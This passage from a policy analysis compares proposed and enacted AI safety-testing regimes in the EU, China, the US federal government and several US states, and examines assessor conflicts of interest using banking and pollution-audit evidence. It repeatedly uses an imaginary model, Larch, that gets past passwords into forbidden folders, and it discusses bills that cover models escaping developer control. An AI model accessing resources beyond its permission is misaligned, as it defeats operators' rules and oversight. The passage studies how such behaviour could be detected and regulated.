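Models that came onto the EU market from 2 August 2025 have had to meet the duties since that date, while providers of older models generally have until August 2027. The AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, did not change this timetable. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The duties of frontier developers under Article 55 and the Office's new powers over those developers stayed in force.

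It is also unclear how strictly the Office will enforce the law. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and companies discuss problems before anyone uses formal powers. This could work well with companies that want to comply, but a developer with a weak testing plan may have several of these discussions before the Office fines it.

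### China's question bank

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, is the most literal version of a fixed test. It replaces general phrases about adequate testing with numbers. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The other fourteen cover commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

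For its safety assessment, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. It needs 50 questions on each of the first 17 types and 20 on each of the other 14. That comes to

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130

so the company can spread the remaining 870 questions as it likes. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test whether the model refuses the right things. One holds questions that it should refuse, and the other holds questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. According to a guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, testers sample 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, which allows up to 15 mistakes in each. Western proposals could usefully borrow the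 second limit, because without it a company could pass with a model that refuses nearly everything.

An inspector can check all of this quickly, which is the main advantage of a prescriptive rule. The standard also has the weaknesses that critics of prescriptive rules would predict. None of the 31 types explicitly covers help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes control, so Larch could pass without anyone noticing its habit. A pass rate of 90% may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but it would be far too low for questions about how to make nerve gas. And because each company normally writes its own questions, scores of 93% at two companies may not be equivalent, even though both tests follow the same standard.

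Most of the testing also resembles a benchmark more than red teaming. The company has to keep its questions up to date, but the question-bank procedure doesn't require testers to change tactics when an attempt fails.

The standard sets specific numbers, but the letters GB/T mark it as recommended rather than mandatory. The 90% rate is in the main text, while the instructions for building the question banks are in an appendix "for reference". In practice the standard carries more weight than a recommendation because it supports the government's system for filing and registering AI services. The translators still doubt how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition" in the Chinese industry. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are among the companies under test, also helped to draft the standard.

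### S. 2938 has no pass mark

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the government do the testing. The Department of Energy would have 90 days from the bill's passage to set up an evaluation program for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The program would need red teams "with expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors", and its attacks would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks officials expect in the real world.

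Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requested, which could include the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Nobody could deploy an advanced system without doing both. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

The bill bans deployment by a developer that has not taken part in the program or has not supplied the information. The ban does not mention the test result. Some press accounts nevertheless describe the program as an approval process. The news digest *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* says that it "requires advanced AI systems to meet specified safety criteria before consumer deployment", but the bill contains no such requirement.

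Suppose the government's red team finds that Larch gets into a forbidden folder in a third of its trials. That would count as a "loss-of-control scenario" under the bill, which defines the term to include a system that breaks its operators' rules. The Department would send the developer a formal report and could recommend ways to contain the model. If the developer had cooperated fully, it could then release Larch the next day. If a Secretary argued that "participate", which the bill leaves undefined, includes following the advice, a court would probably disagree, because the measures in the bill are only "recommended".

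The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, reads the bill more accurately in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. It praises the bill for requiring "disclosure before deployment" and for giving the government information on which to act later. Within 360 days of passage, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Like California's SB 53, the bill is partly a way to gather evidence for later laws, but officials would collect the evidence themselves rather than having to rely on what the companies chose to summarise.

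Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would likewise require certain developers to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI has proposed a similar requirement, with CAISI as the tester. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan would make evaluation before release mandatory, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore miss deadlines, and developers could release models untested. S. 2938 has no such deadline, but it does not make a developer wait for the tester's report.

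### Proposals that would stop a release

Other American proposals would let the government keep a model off the market. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). ARI's blueprint would allow senior officials to halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this emergency power, a model would not have to pass any test before going on sale.

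Sexton thinks emergency powers are not enough. He criticises the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that relies on private auditors, because it never requires anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. An auditor who saw an imminent catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then step in, but nobody would have to make a decision if the auditor saw something merely worrying.

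The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, goes further than any of these. According to the institute's summary, the proposal requires independent safety testing before the systems it covers "are used or deployed", and bans the most dangerous ones outright. The word "used" suggests that a company would need the test even for a model it ran only internally. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban would not cover internal use.

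An outright ban is stricter than a requirement to pass a test, because the company could not release the system whatever the test results. It removes the company's discretion completely, but only for systems already classified as forbidden. Officials would still need a reliable way to tell which systems belong in that class, and for a new model that probably means testing it.

### How much the developer still designs

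The arguments for fixed tests support stricter rules than the European law provides. Article 55 binds every frontier developer on the EU market, so it prevents rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests, but it does less to prevent them from gaining one by choosing easier tests. A company that follows the Code picks its methods, writes the scenarios, hires the outside evaluators and decides what level of capability is too much.

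Two companies could have identical models that give a novice some real help towards a biological weapon, but set different criteria for acceptable risk. One might treat any real help as unacceptable until its safeguards have survived a month of attack, while the other might accept the risk until the model can guide a novice through the whole process. Only the first would delay its launch, but both could send the AI Office a reasoned justification. The more careful company would still lose customers to its rival, despite the testing duty.

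The AI Office has had the power to reject the second company's criteria since August 2026, and it can close that gap if it is willing to do so. A harmonised standard could narrow the gap for all developers at once by fixing some of the methods and thresholds. Until one exists, officials have to challenge developers' choices one company at a time, and they need enough skill to win an argument with a model's developers.

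## The case for compulsory assessment by independent testers who choose the method

Europe's AI Office can successfully challenge a developer's choices only if its officials have enough expertise. Some American legislators would instead use outside assessors who already have it. Under their proposals, the law would require developers to undergo an assessment and would control who may carry it out, but the assessor would choose the tests and replace them as the technology changes.

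This proposal accepts an argument from each of the other two positions: test methods go out of date too quickly for a statute to list them, and a company that judges its own risk can declare its system low-risk and launch it. An outside assessor can stop using a jailbreak as soon as it no longer works, and has no launch date to meet. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed this approach and promotes it to policymakers, wants government-licensed assessors to compete with each other. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, thinks it is a mistake to try to write perfect rules, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law.

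An assessor who chooses the method can test for a problem that legislators did not foresee. When examining the imaginary Larch, for example, the assessor could read the engineers' notes on its password habit, invent a hundred jobs that each involve a forbidden folder, and count how often the model opened it.

### How much an outsider can find out

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods, measures and pass criteria, instead of checking the ones the company picked. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold. They would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse if the company changed the model enough that those assumptions no longer held.

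The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more confidential information and less need to trust the company's statements, and it covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
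- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At level 4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Even a good auditor today has to take some things on trust. If Larch's developer left the notes about passwords out of the files it handed over, a level 1 auditor might never learn of them. A dishonest company could still fool any assessment that a legislature can compel today.

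Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, and their employers would probably gain customers from a law that required independent testing.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill of this kind is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader package, the Great American AI Act, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

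The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sorts their developers into tiers by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A company enters a higher tier only if it exceeds the revenue limit and reaches the spending limit.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
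| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed assessor |

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large developer would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as California already requires under SB 53, but Commerce would set minimum requirements for that framework.

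The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor would describe any significant departures and examine the company's internal controls. None of this would test the model. If Larch's framework promised two weeks of biology tests and the company ran them, the auditor could sign a clean report even if no one had examined the password habit.

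### What the licensed assessor would do

The bill calls the licensed assessor an independent verification organization, or IVO. The IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, including for models the company used only internally. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

The assessor would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. Each report would start a short exchange:

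1. The assessor sends the report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the assessor what it has done, or means to do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends Commerce a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

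An assessor that later decided a favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because the model had gained a new ability, would have seven days to report that too. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time. A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

The bill requires a developer to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, but does not clearly require it to follow them. Commerce could make some corrections compulsory by regulation.

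The bill requires an assessment but does not expressly require anyone to attack the model. It mentions red teaming only once, in a list of subjects on which states could no longer impose new duties. A competent assessor would surely test Larch before judging whether its safeguards were adequate, and Commerce could add adversarial testing to its minimum requirements for assessments. Until it did, an assessment based mainly on reading documents might satisfy the bill.

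Reports also follow a calendar, so a developer could launch a model just after one report and wait months for the next, unless the assessor or Commerce stepped in.

Then there is the standard that assessors would apply. Fathom praises the bill for setting a single public standard, which is that a developer must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Larch's developer expects the model to bring $50 billion of benefits, and the assessor sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

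0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

so on a simple reading Larch is acceptable, although most people would want a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster fixed first. The assessor would also need a figure for the benefits. Red teaming does not supply one, and the obvious place to get it is the developer.

### Getting and losing a licence

An organisation applying to become an assessor would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the organisation's staff qualifications, its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

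The main difference from a fixed test is that assessors choose the method. Officials approve it without having to invent it, and two assessors can use different methods at the same time. However, their results may be hard to compare, which was one of the reasons for wanting fixed tests.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of six grounds:

- the assessor's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
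- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- it lost its independence from the industry
- models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
- it broke its other duties under the assessment section.

The fifth ground deals directly with outdated tests, since an assessor that kept using old jailbreaks could lose its business. The fourth holds assessors responsible for results, but an assessor could keep its licence if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This defence gives assessors a good reason to put their worries in writing. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable worry, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

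People harmed by a model could sue the organisation that had assessed it only in cases of death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would assess a product that might cause a billion dollars of damage, but with this much protection a careless assessor could lose little except its licence.

The bill also sets no fixed date by which assessments must begin. Developers would have a year from the day Commerce licensed the first assessor able to take on a client. If Commerce found no applicant good enough, or was slow to license one, the duty would not start.

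### The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers

An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The first order would be provisional. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

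No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose six weeks of sales because of a mistaken judgement. In exchange, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would address Sexton's complaint that the government had suspended Claude Fable 5 without published criteria.

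It would not address his other complaint, about models that are merely worrying. Fathom supports the bill but also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026) reported in June, before the sponsors introduced the bill, that some Democrats and advocacy groups thought it would fail to rein in AI companies. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, report incidents or submit to outside assessments, so a weak federal rule would be worse than none in any state that had planned a stronger one.

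### Illinois and California

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. But Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that these audits mainly check whether companies follow their own safety guidelines and make the disclosures the law requires.

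California has started by setting rules for those who assess AI. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state framework for independent verification organizations to assess AI. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

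Neither law yet requires a frontier developer to have a model tested. Delaying that requirement may be sensible, since a duty to hire an assessor does little good if nobody competent is available. But competent people may not become assessors until a law guarantees them customers, which California has not done.

### The Massachusetts evaluations

Massachusetts may be the first state to require an independent evaluation of the models themselves. The text that the Massachusetts Senate (2026) adopted as amendment 471 to an economic development bill requires a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. Separately, it requires an independent evaluation of a large developer's frontier models for every category of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days.

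The evaluator would get access to unredacted documents and to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones. It would consider what the models can do, how someone might misuse them and how good the safeguards are. It would also judge how far the models could automate AI research, and whether that would make other dangers worse or harder to monitor.

The developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The evaluator would have to review it and state whether it disagrees with any of the report's claims, including the overall level of risk. The evaluator would also have to publish its own report, with limited redactions, within 30 days of giving it to the company. If a manager had written "low risk" about Larch, a named outsider would then have to agree or disagree in public.

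The Massachusetts Senate's press release *Economic Development Bill* (2026) calls this "independent safety testing". The amendment calls it "evaluation" and lets evaluators choose their methods, which they have to describe. It does not mention red teaming, but an evaluator who never tried to break a model would have to say so in the description.

| Scheme | What the outsider examines | How often |
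|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act audit | Whether the developer followed its framework | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act assessment | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | At least every six months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer followed its own guidelines and made its disclosures | Yearly |
| Massachusetts audit | Whether the developer met most of the bill's framework and disclosure duties | Yearly |
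| Massachusetts evaluation | The danger posed by the models, and the developer's own risk report | At least every 120 days |

The evaluation would not control release, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. There would be no requirement to pass, only a strong duty to test and publish.

The Massachusetts bill has no final text yet. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) traces its progress. The House version, which passed by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, has no provisions on frontier AI. The Senate passed its own version later that month. Six legislators from the two chambers began trying to agree on one bill on 30 July, but had not done so by early December. The bill dies with the session unless both chambers pass an agreed version by 5 January 2027.

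The Senate's text would start the evaluations on 1 January 2027 for companies that already qualify. A bill passed in the last days of the session could miss that date, so the negotiators would probably need to move the date.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Ryan reports that Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

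OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois. In August, its policy executives warned legislators by letter that "fragmented oversight" across the country would be an unhappy result, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months.

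The comparison with car inspection is fair, but it partly supports the other side. A car inspector can check the brake lights and go no further because the manufacturer's engine design has a long safety record, whereas a new frontier model has no such record.

OpenAI also told Ryan that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. The amendment does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Evaluators would take up staff time and perhaps some computing power, and a company might choose to delay a launch until a report was ready, but these possibilities are not enough to support OpenAI's claim.

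OpenAI's argument about security is better. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) gives the company's reasons for wanting Congress, rather than the states, to require technical assessments. Congress could set one standard for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model is a target for thieves, and there would be many more targets if many states approved their own evaluators.

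Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published that essay on 9 September 2026 to call for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two California laws on assessors, and said OpenAI had supported Illinois's SB 315 and the audits in the Massachusetts bill. He attributed some of the company's new endorsements to a recent jump in AI capabilities. His list is consistent with OpenAI's opposition in Massachusetts, where the company accepts the yearly audit but objects to the evaluation.

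OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal framework that builds on the state laws and makes CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, the main federal institution for frontier safety. OpenAI therefore accepts compulsory testing, but wants a federal agency to have the central role.

Anthropic also wants a national law. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), relying on Politico's reporting, describes a draft that the company had shown to legislators by October. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. Evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1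 billion of damage. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

This is more cautious than the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary could act first and face a court later. The 72 hours would also start only when the evaluator finished the assessment. If an evaluator found something alarming in the second week of an eight-week assessment, the draft as reported would not require it to tell anyone for another six weeks. The FRONTIER Act avoids this delay by counting from when the assessor decides that the risk is imminent.

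Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluations, so it might partly cancel the Massachusetts law the company is backing. The two positions may be consistent, since a strict state law gives Congress a reason to act. But Anthropic's disagreement with OpenAI is narrower than it looks, because both companies want one national system and differ mostly on how much the states should demand in the meantime.

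### Who pays the assessor

The main criticism of all these schemes is that companies would choose and pay their own assessors, which is probably the biggest pitfall of the evaluator's job. In October, News From The States (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that legislators were still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

Most of the texts forbid a company from making payment depend on the result. Anthropic's draft, the Massachusetts amendment and the FRONTIER Act's section on compliance audits all include this rule. The FRONTIER Act does not repeat it for licensed assessors, who do the more important work, and leaves their conflicts of interest and funding to Commerce's regulations.

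Even where the rule applies, it misses the usual way a client puts pressure on an auditor, which is by hiring somebody else next time. Suppose an assessor earns $10 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Suppose also that a lenient report carries a 1% chance of exposure, which would cost the assessor a licence worth $100 million. The expected losses are

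harsh report: 0.30 × $10 million = $3 million

lenient report: 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

so the assessor does better by going easy on the developer, although no contract mentions the result. If the chance of exposure rose to 5%, the lenient report would cost $5 million and honesty would pay. How often somebody checks the assessors may therefore matter more than how strictly the law words its ban on conflicts.

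Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, and could read the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. Congress's auditors would report every year on the number of licensed assessors and their independence. But the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, so the deterrent would depend on the department's budget and interest.

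*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several further protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard terms of engagement would stop companies shopping around for a friendly auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, which researchers have tested on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

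Only the Massachusetts text provides for evaluators to be paid by someone other than the developer. The state's attorney general would have to arrange government or pooled funding, if the legislature provided the money, and a developer could pay its evaluator directly only where no such funding existed. Evaluators could not depend financially on the developer, and would have to certify this to the attorney general and list their other recent work for the company. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on their record of finding real problems, so a lenient firm might lose its reputation even if it kept its clients.

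The attorney general would have a year to develop this plan, but the evaluations would begin in January 2027. Developers would probably pay for at least the first few rounds.

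## Whether organisations that assess their own risk understate it

A lenient assessor would matter less if developers judged their own risks accurately. Nobody has measured how well AI developers do this, because the disasters that worry legislators have not happened. Researchers studying other industries have mostly found that organisations understate their risk when a low figure saves them money and outsiders cannot easily check it. A developer can also skip a worthwhile test without understating its risk.

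### Who gains from a test

Let a test cost the developer c, including the cost of any delay. It cuts the chance of some harm by d, because the company fixes what the testers find. The harm would cost everyone together H, and the developer would bear a share s of that through lawsuits and lost sales. A developer that cares only about money runs the test when

s × d × H > c

but society gains from the test whenever

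d × H > c

A legal duty to test therefore helps only when the test is worth its cost to society but not to the developer.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a harm of $10 billion and a test that costs $25 million and cuts the chance of the harm by half a percentage point. The developer would bear 5% of the damage. Then

gain to society: 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million

gain to the developer: 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million

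The test's benefit to society is twice its cost, but the developer would lose $22.5 million by running it. The developer would skip the test even if it knew these numbers exactly and published them, because other people bear most of the risk.

The answer changes with the size of the harm.

| Harm | Gain to society | Gain to the developer | Effect of a duty to run the $25 million test |
|---|---|---|---|
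| $1 billion | $5 million | $0.25 million | Wastes $20 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $2.5 million | Society is $25 million better off |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $50 million | None, because the developer tests anyway |

On these numbers, the duty helps for harms between $5 billion and $100 billion. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic damage at $1 billion, where the same duty would waste money. A more effective test would lower both limits. If a test is useless, d is zero, and requiring it wastes money however large the harm.

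### Why a company might prefer not to know

A bad test result can cost a company money, because it may have to retrain the model, postpone the launch and answer questions from officials. The result also leaves a record that can be used against the company in court. Suppose testers find that Larch, an imaginary model, gets past passwords in a third of its trials, and the company releases it anyway. If Larch later breaks into a hospital's files, the patients' lawyers can show a jury the test report. If the company had never run the test, the lawyers would have to argue that it should have done so.

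Let p be the chance of a bad result and k the extra legal cost of having that result on file. The developer now tests only when

s × d × H > c + p × k

If a test has a 10% chance of a bad result, and a bad result adds $100 million (k) to the developer's legal bill, testing costs the developer another $10 million on average. In the $10 billion example, this raises its loss from testing from $22.5 million to $32.5 million. Society's gain hardly changes, because most of k is a transfer from the company to its victims. The developer's fear of this extra liability therefore widens the range of cases in which a duty to test helps.

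The law can reduce a company's fear of what a test might reveal without requiring the test. Courts could treat the failure to run an ordinary test as negligence, so that a company could have to pay damages for not testing. Alternatively, a legislature could reduce the penalty for faults that a company finds and reports itself.

Competition adds to c, because a delay costs more when a rival launches on time.

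### Lawsuits, customers and insurers

Other pressures raise s, the developer's share of the harm. A developer that causes a disaster can expect lawsuits, a damaged reputation and new regulation. A hospital might refuse to buy Larch without seeing test results, and an insurer might charge more to cover an untested model. In the $10 billion example, the developer would run the test even if no law required it once s passed 50%.

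These pressures are probably weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $20 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would bear at most 2% of it. For small, embarrassing harms, a developer can even lose more than the damage it caused. A chatbot that insults a customer does very little damage, but could bring its maker a week of bad press. If that is right, companies left to themselves will test too little for catastrophic harms, while testing thoroughly for minor ones such as rudeness.

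None of this shows that companies misreport risk. But a rule that ties their obligations to their own risk estimates gives them a reason to do so, and banking regulators have tried such rules on a large scale.

### Banks that model their own losses

Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses do not fall on depositors or taxpayers. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Since 2007, international rules called Basel II have let large banks estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate reduces the capital they must hold.

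Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose to have their own risk estimates set their capital requirements. The banks moved their loans to this system in stages, so for several years some of their estimates set capital requirements and others did not. A firm might borrow from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default, but a lower estimate saved money only for the bank that had moved its loan. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

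The averages across all the loans, from 2008 to 2012, point the same way.

| | Loans where the estimate set the capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with lower estimated risk defaulted more often. The banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests the banks knew these loans were riskier. If regulators had used actual default rates, these banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the loans.

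The banks assessed their own risk under supervision. Supervisors had to approve each model first, the bank had to have used it for at least three years, and it had to validate the model every year afterwards. This is some evidence against the view that officials can judge a developer's practices even if they could not design them.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new system, its estimate of the loan's risk did not suddenly fall. The understatement was worse in loans made after the reform, as if the models had become less reliable once money depended on them. But the models that set capital requirements were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. An organisation can know its risks better than anybody else and still understate the total, so a developer's expertise is a good reason to use its knowledge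 but not to accept its estimate.

Banks also understated risk more where they had more discretion, and seem to have understated it less for borrowers with an outside credit rating. A supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating, which may have kept banks more honest. This evidence is weak because only 0.1% of the firms had a rating, but it favours giving officials a second opinion.

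### When banks are short of capital

Banks did not always understate their risk. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. Each bank reports a daily limit that it expects its trading losses to exceed on only one day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the limits were accurate, losses would exceed them an average of 0.63 times a quarter. The actual average was 0.54, slightly fewer than expected.

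But the average combines very different periods, as banks exceeded their limits only 0.09 times a quarter before the financial crisis, when they were if anything too cautious, and 1.52 times a quarter during it. Volatile markets explain part of the increase. To separate the effect of markets from that of the banks' own incentives, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with itself over time. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a fairly large drop, it exceeded its limit 1.17 more times in the next quarter. A bank that is short of capital needs immediate relief, and the regulators' penalty for exceeding its limit too often comes only later.

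American loan data show a similar pattern. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that 15 banks reported for loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same loan, and across a whole portfolio the difference in estimated default risk could reach one percentage point. The effect was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Plosser and Santos suggest that regulators should make the expected penalty for reporting a false figure larger than the cost of reporting an honest one.

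An AI developer that is running out of money, or whose rival launches next week, might be the equivalent of a bank short of capital. Its self-assessment could be good in an ordinary month but bad under such pressure, so a regulator who had checked its estimates only in quiet times might trust them too much.

The incentive to understate risk is less direct in AI than in banking, because no AI law uses a fixed formula to convert a risk estimate into a financial cost. But a developer that reports a higher risk may have to add safeguards or delay a release under its own safety framework. The developer also chooses the thresholds in that framework, which the banks could not do.

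### A risk with no record of losses

Researchers could show that banks understated their risk because borrowers default often enough to compare predicted default rates with actual ones. The German data covered about 66,000 lending relationships in 2008 alone, so a bank that predicted a default rate of 1.8% and had one of 2.5% stood out. Researchers can't make this comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened.

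Imagine that a developer puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a thousand when the truth is one in a hundred. The chance of ten years without a disaster is

if the developer is right: 0.999<sup>10</sup> ≈ 99%

if the risk is ten times higher: 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 90%

A decade without losses is likely whichever figure is correct, so it gives a regulator almost no evidence for choosing between them. The developer could understate its risk tenfold and no one could prove it from the record. It might also do so innocently, since it has no losses from which to learn that it is wrong.

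AI developers have more room to understate their risk than banks had, and penalties for wrong estimates would deter them less. But the banking studies cannot show how much developers would understate it. They also cannot prove that a particular developer's estimate is too low, since outsiders could not tell a cautious developer from one that understates its risk.

Outsiders can check narrower claims, such as how often Larch opens a forbidden folder. A regulator could also copy the bank studies by asking several assessors to judge the same model without seeing each other's answers. Large differences would at least show where the answers depended on an assessor's judgement or incentives.

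### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outside checks help only if the outsider reports honestly. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors since 1996. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. The researchers left about half under the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor, and sent independent engineers to some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.

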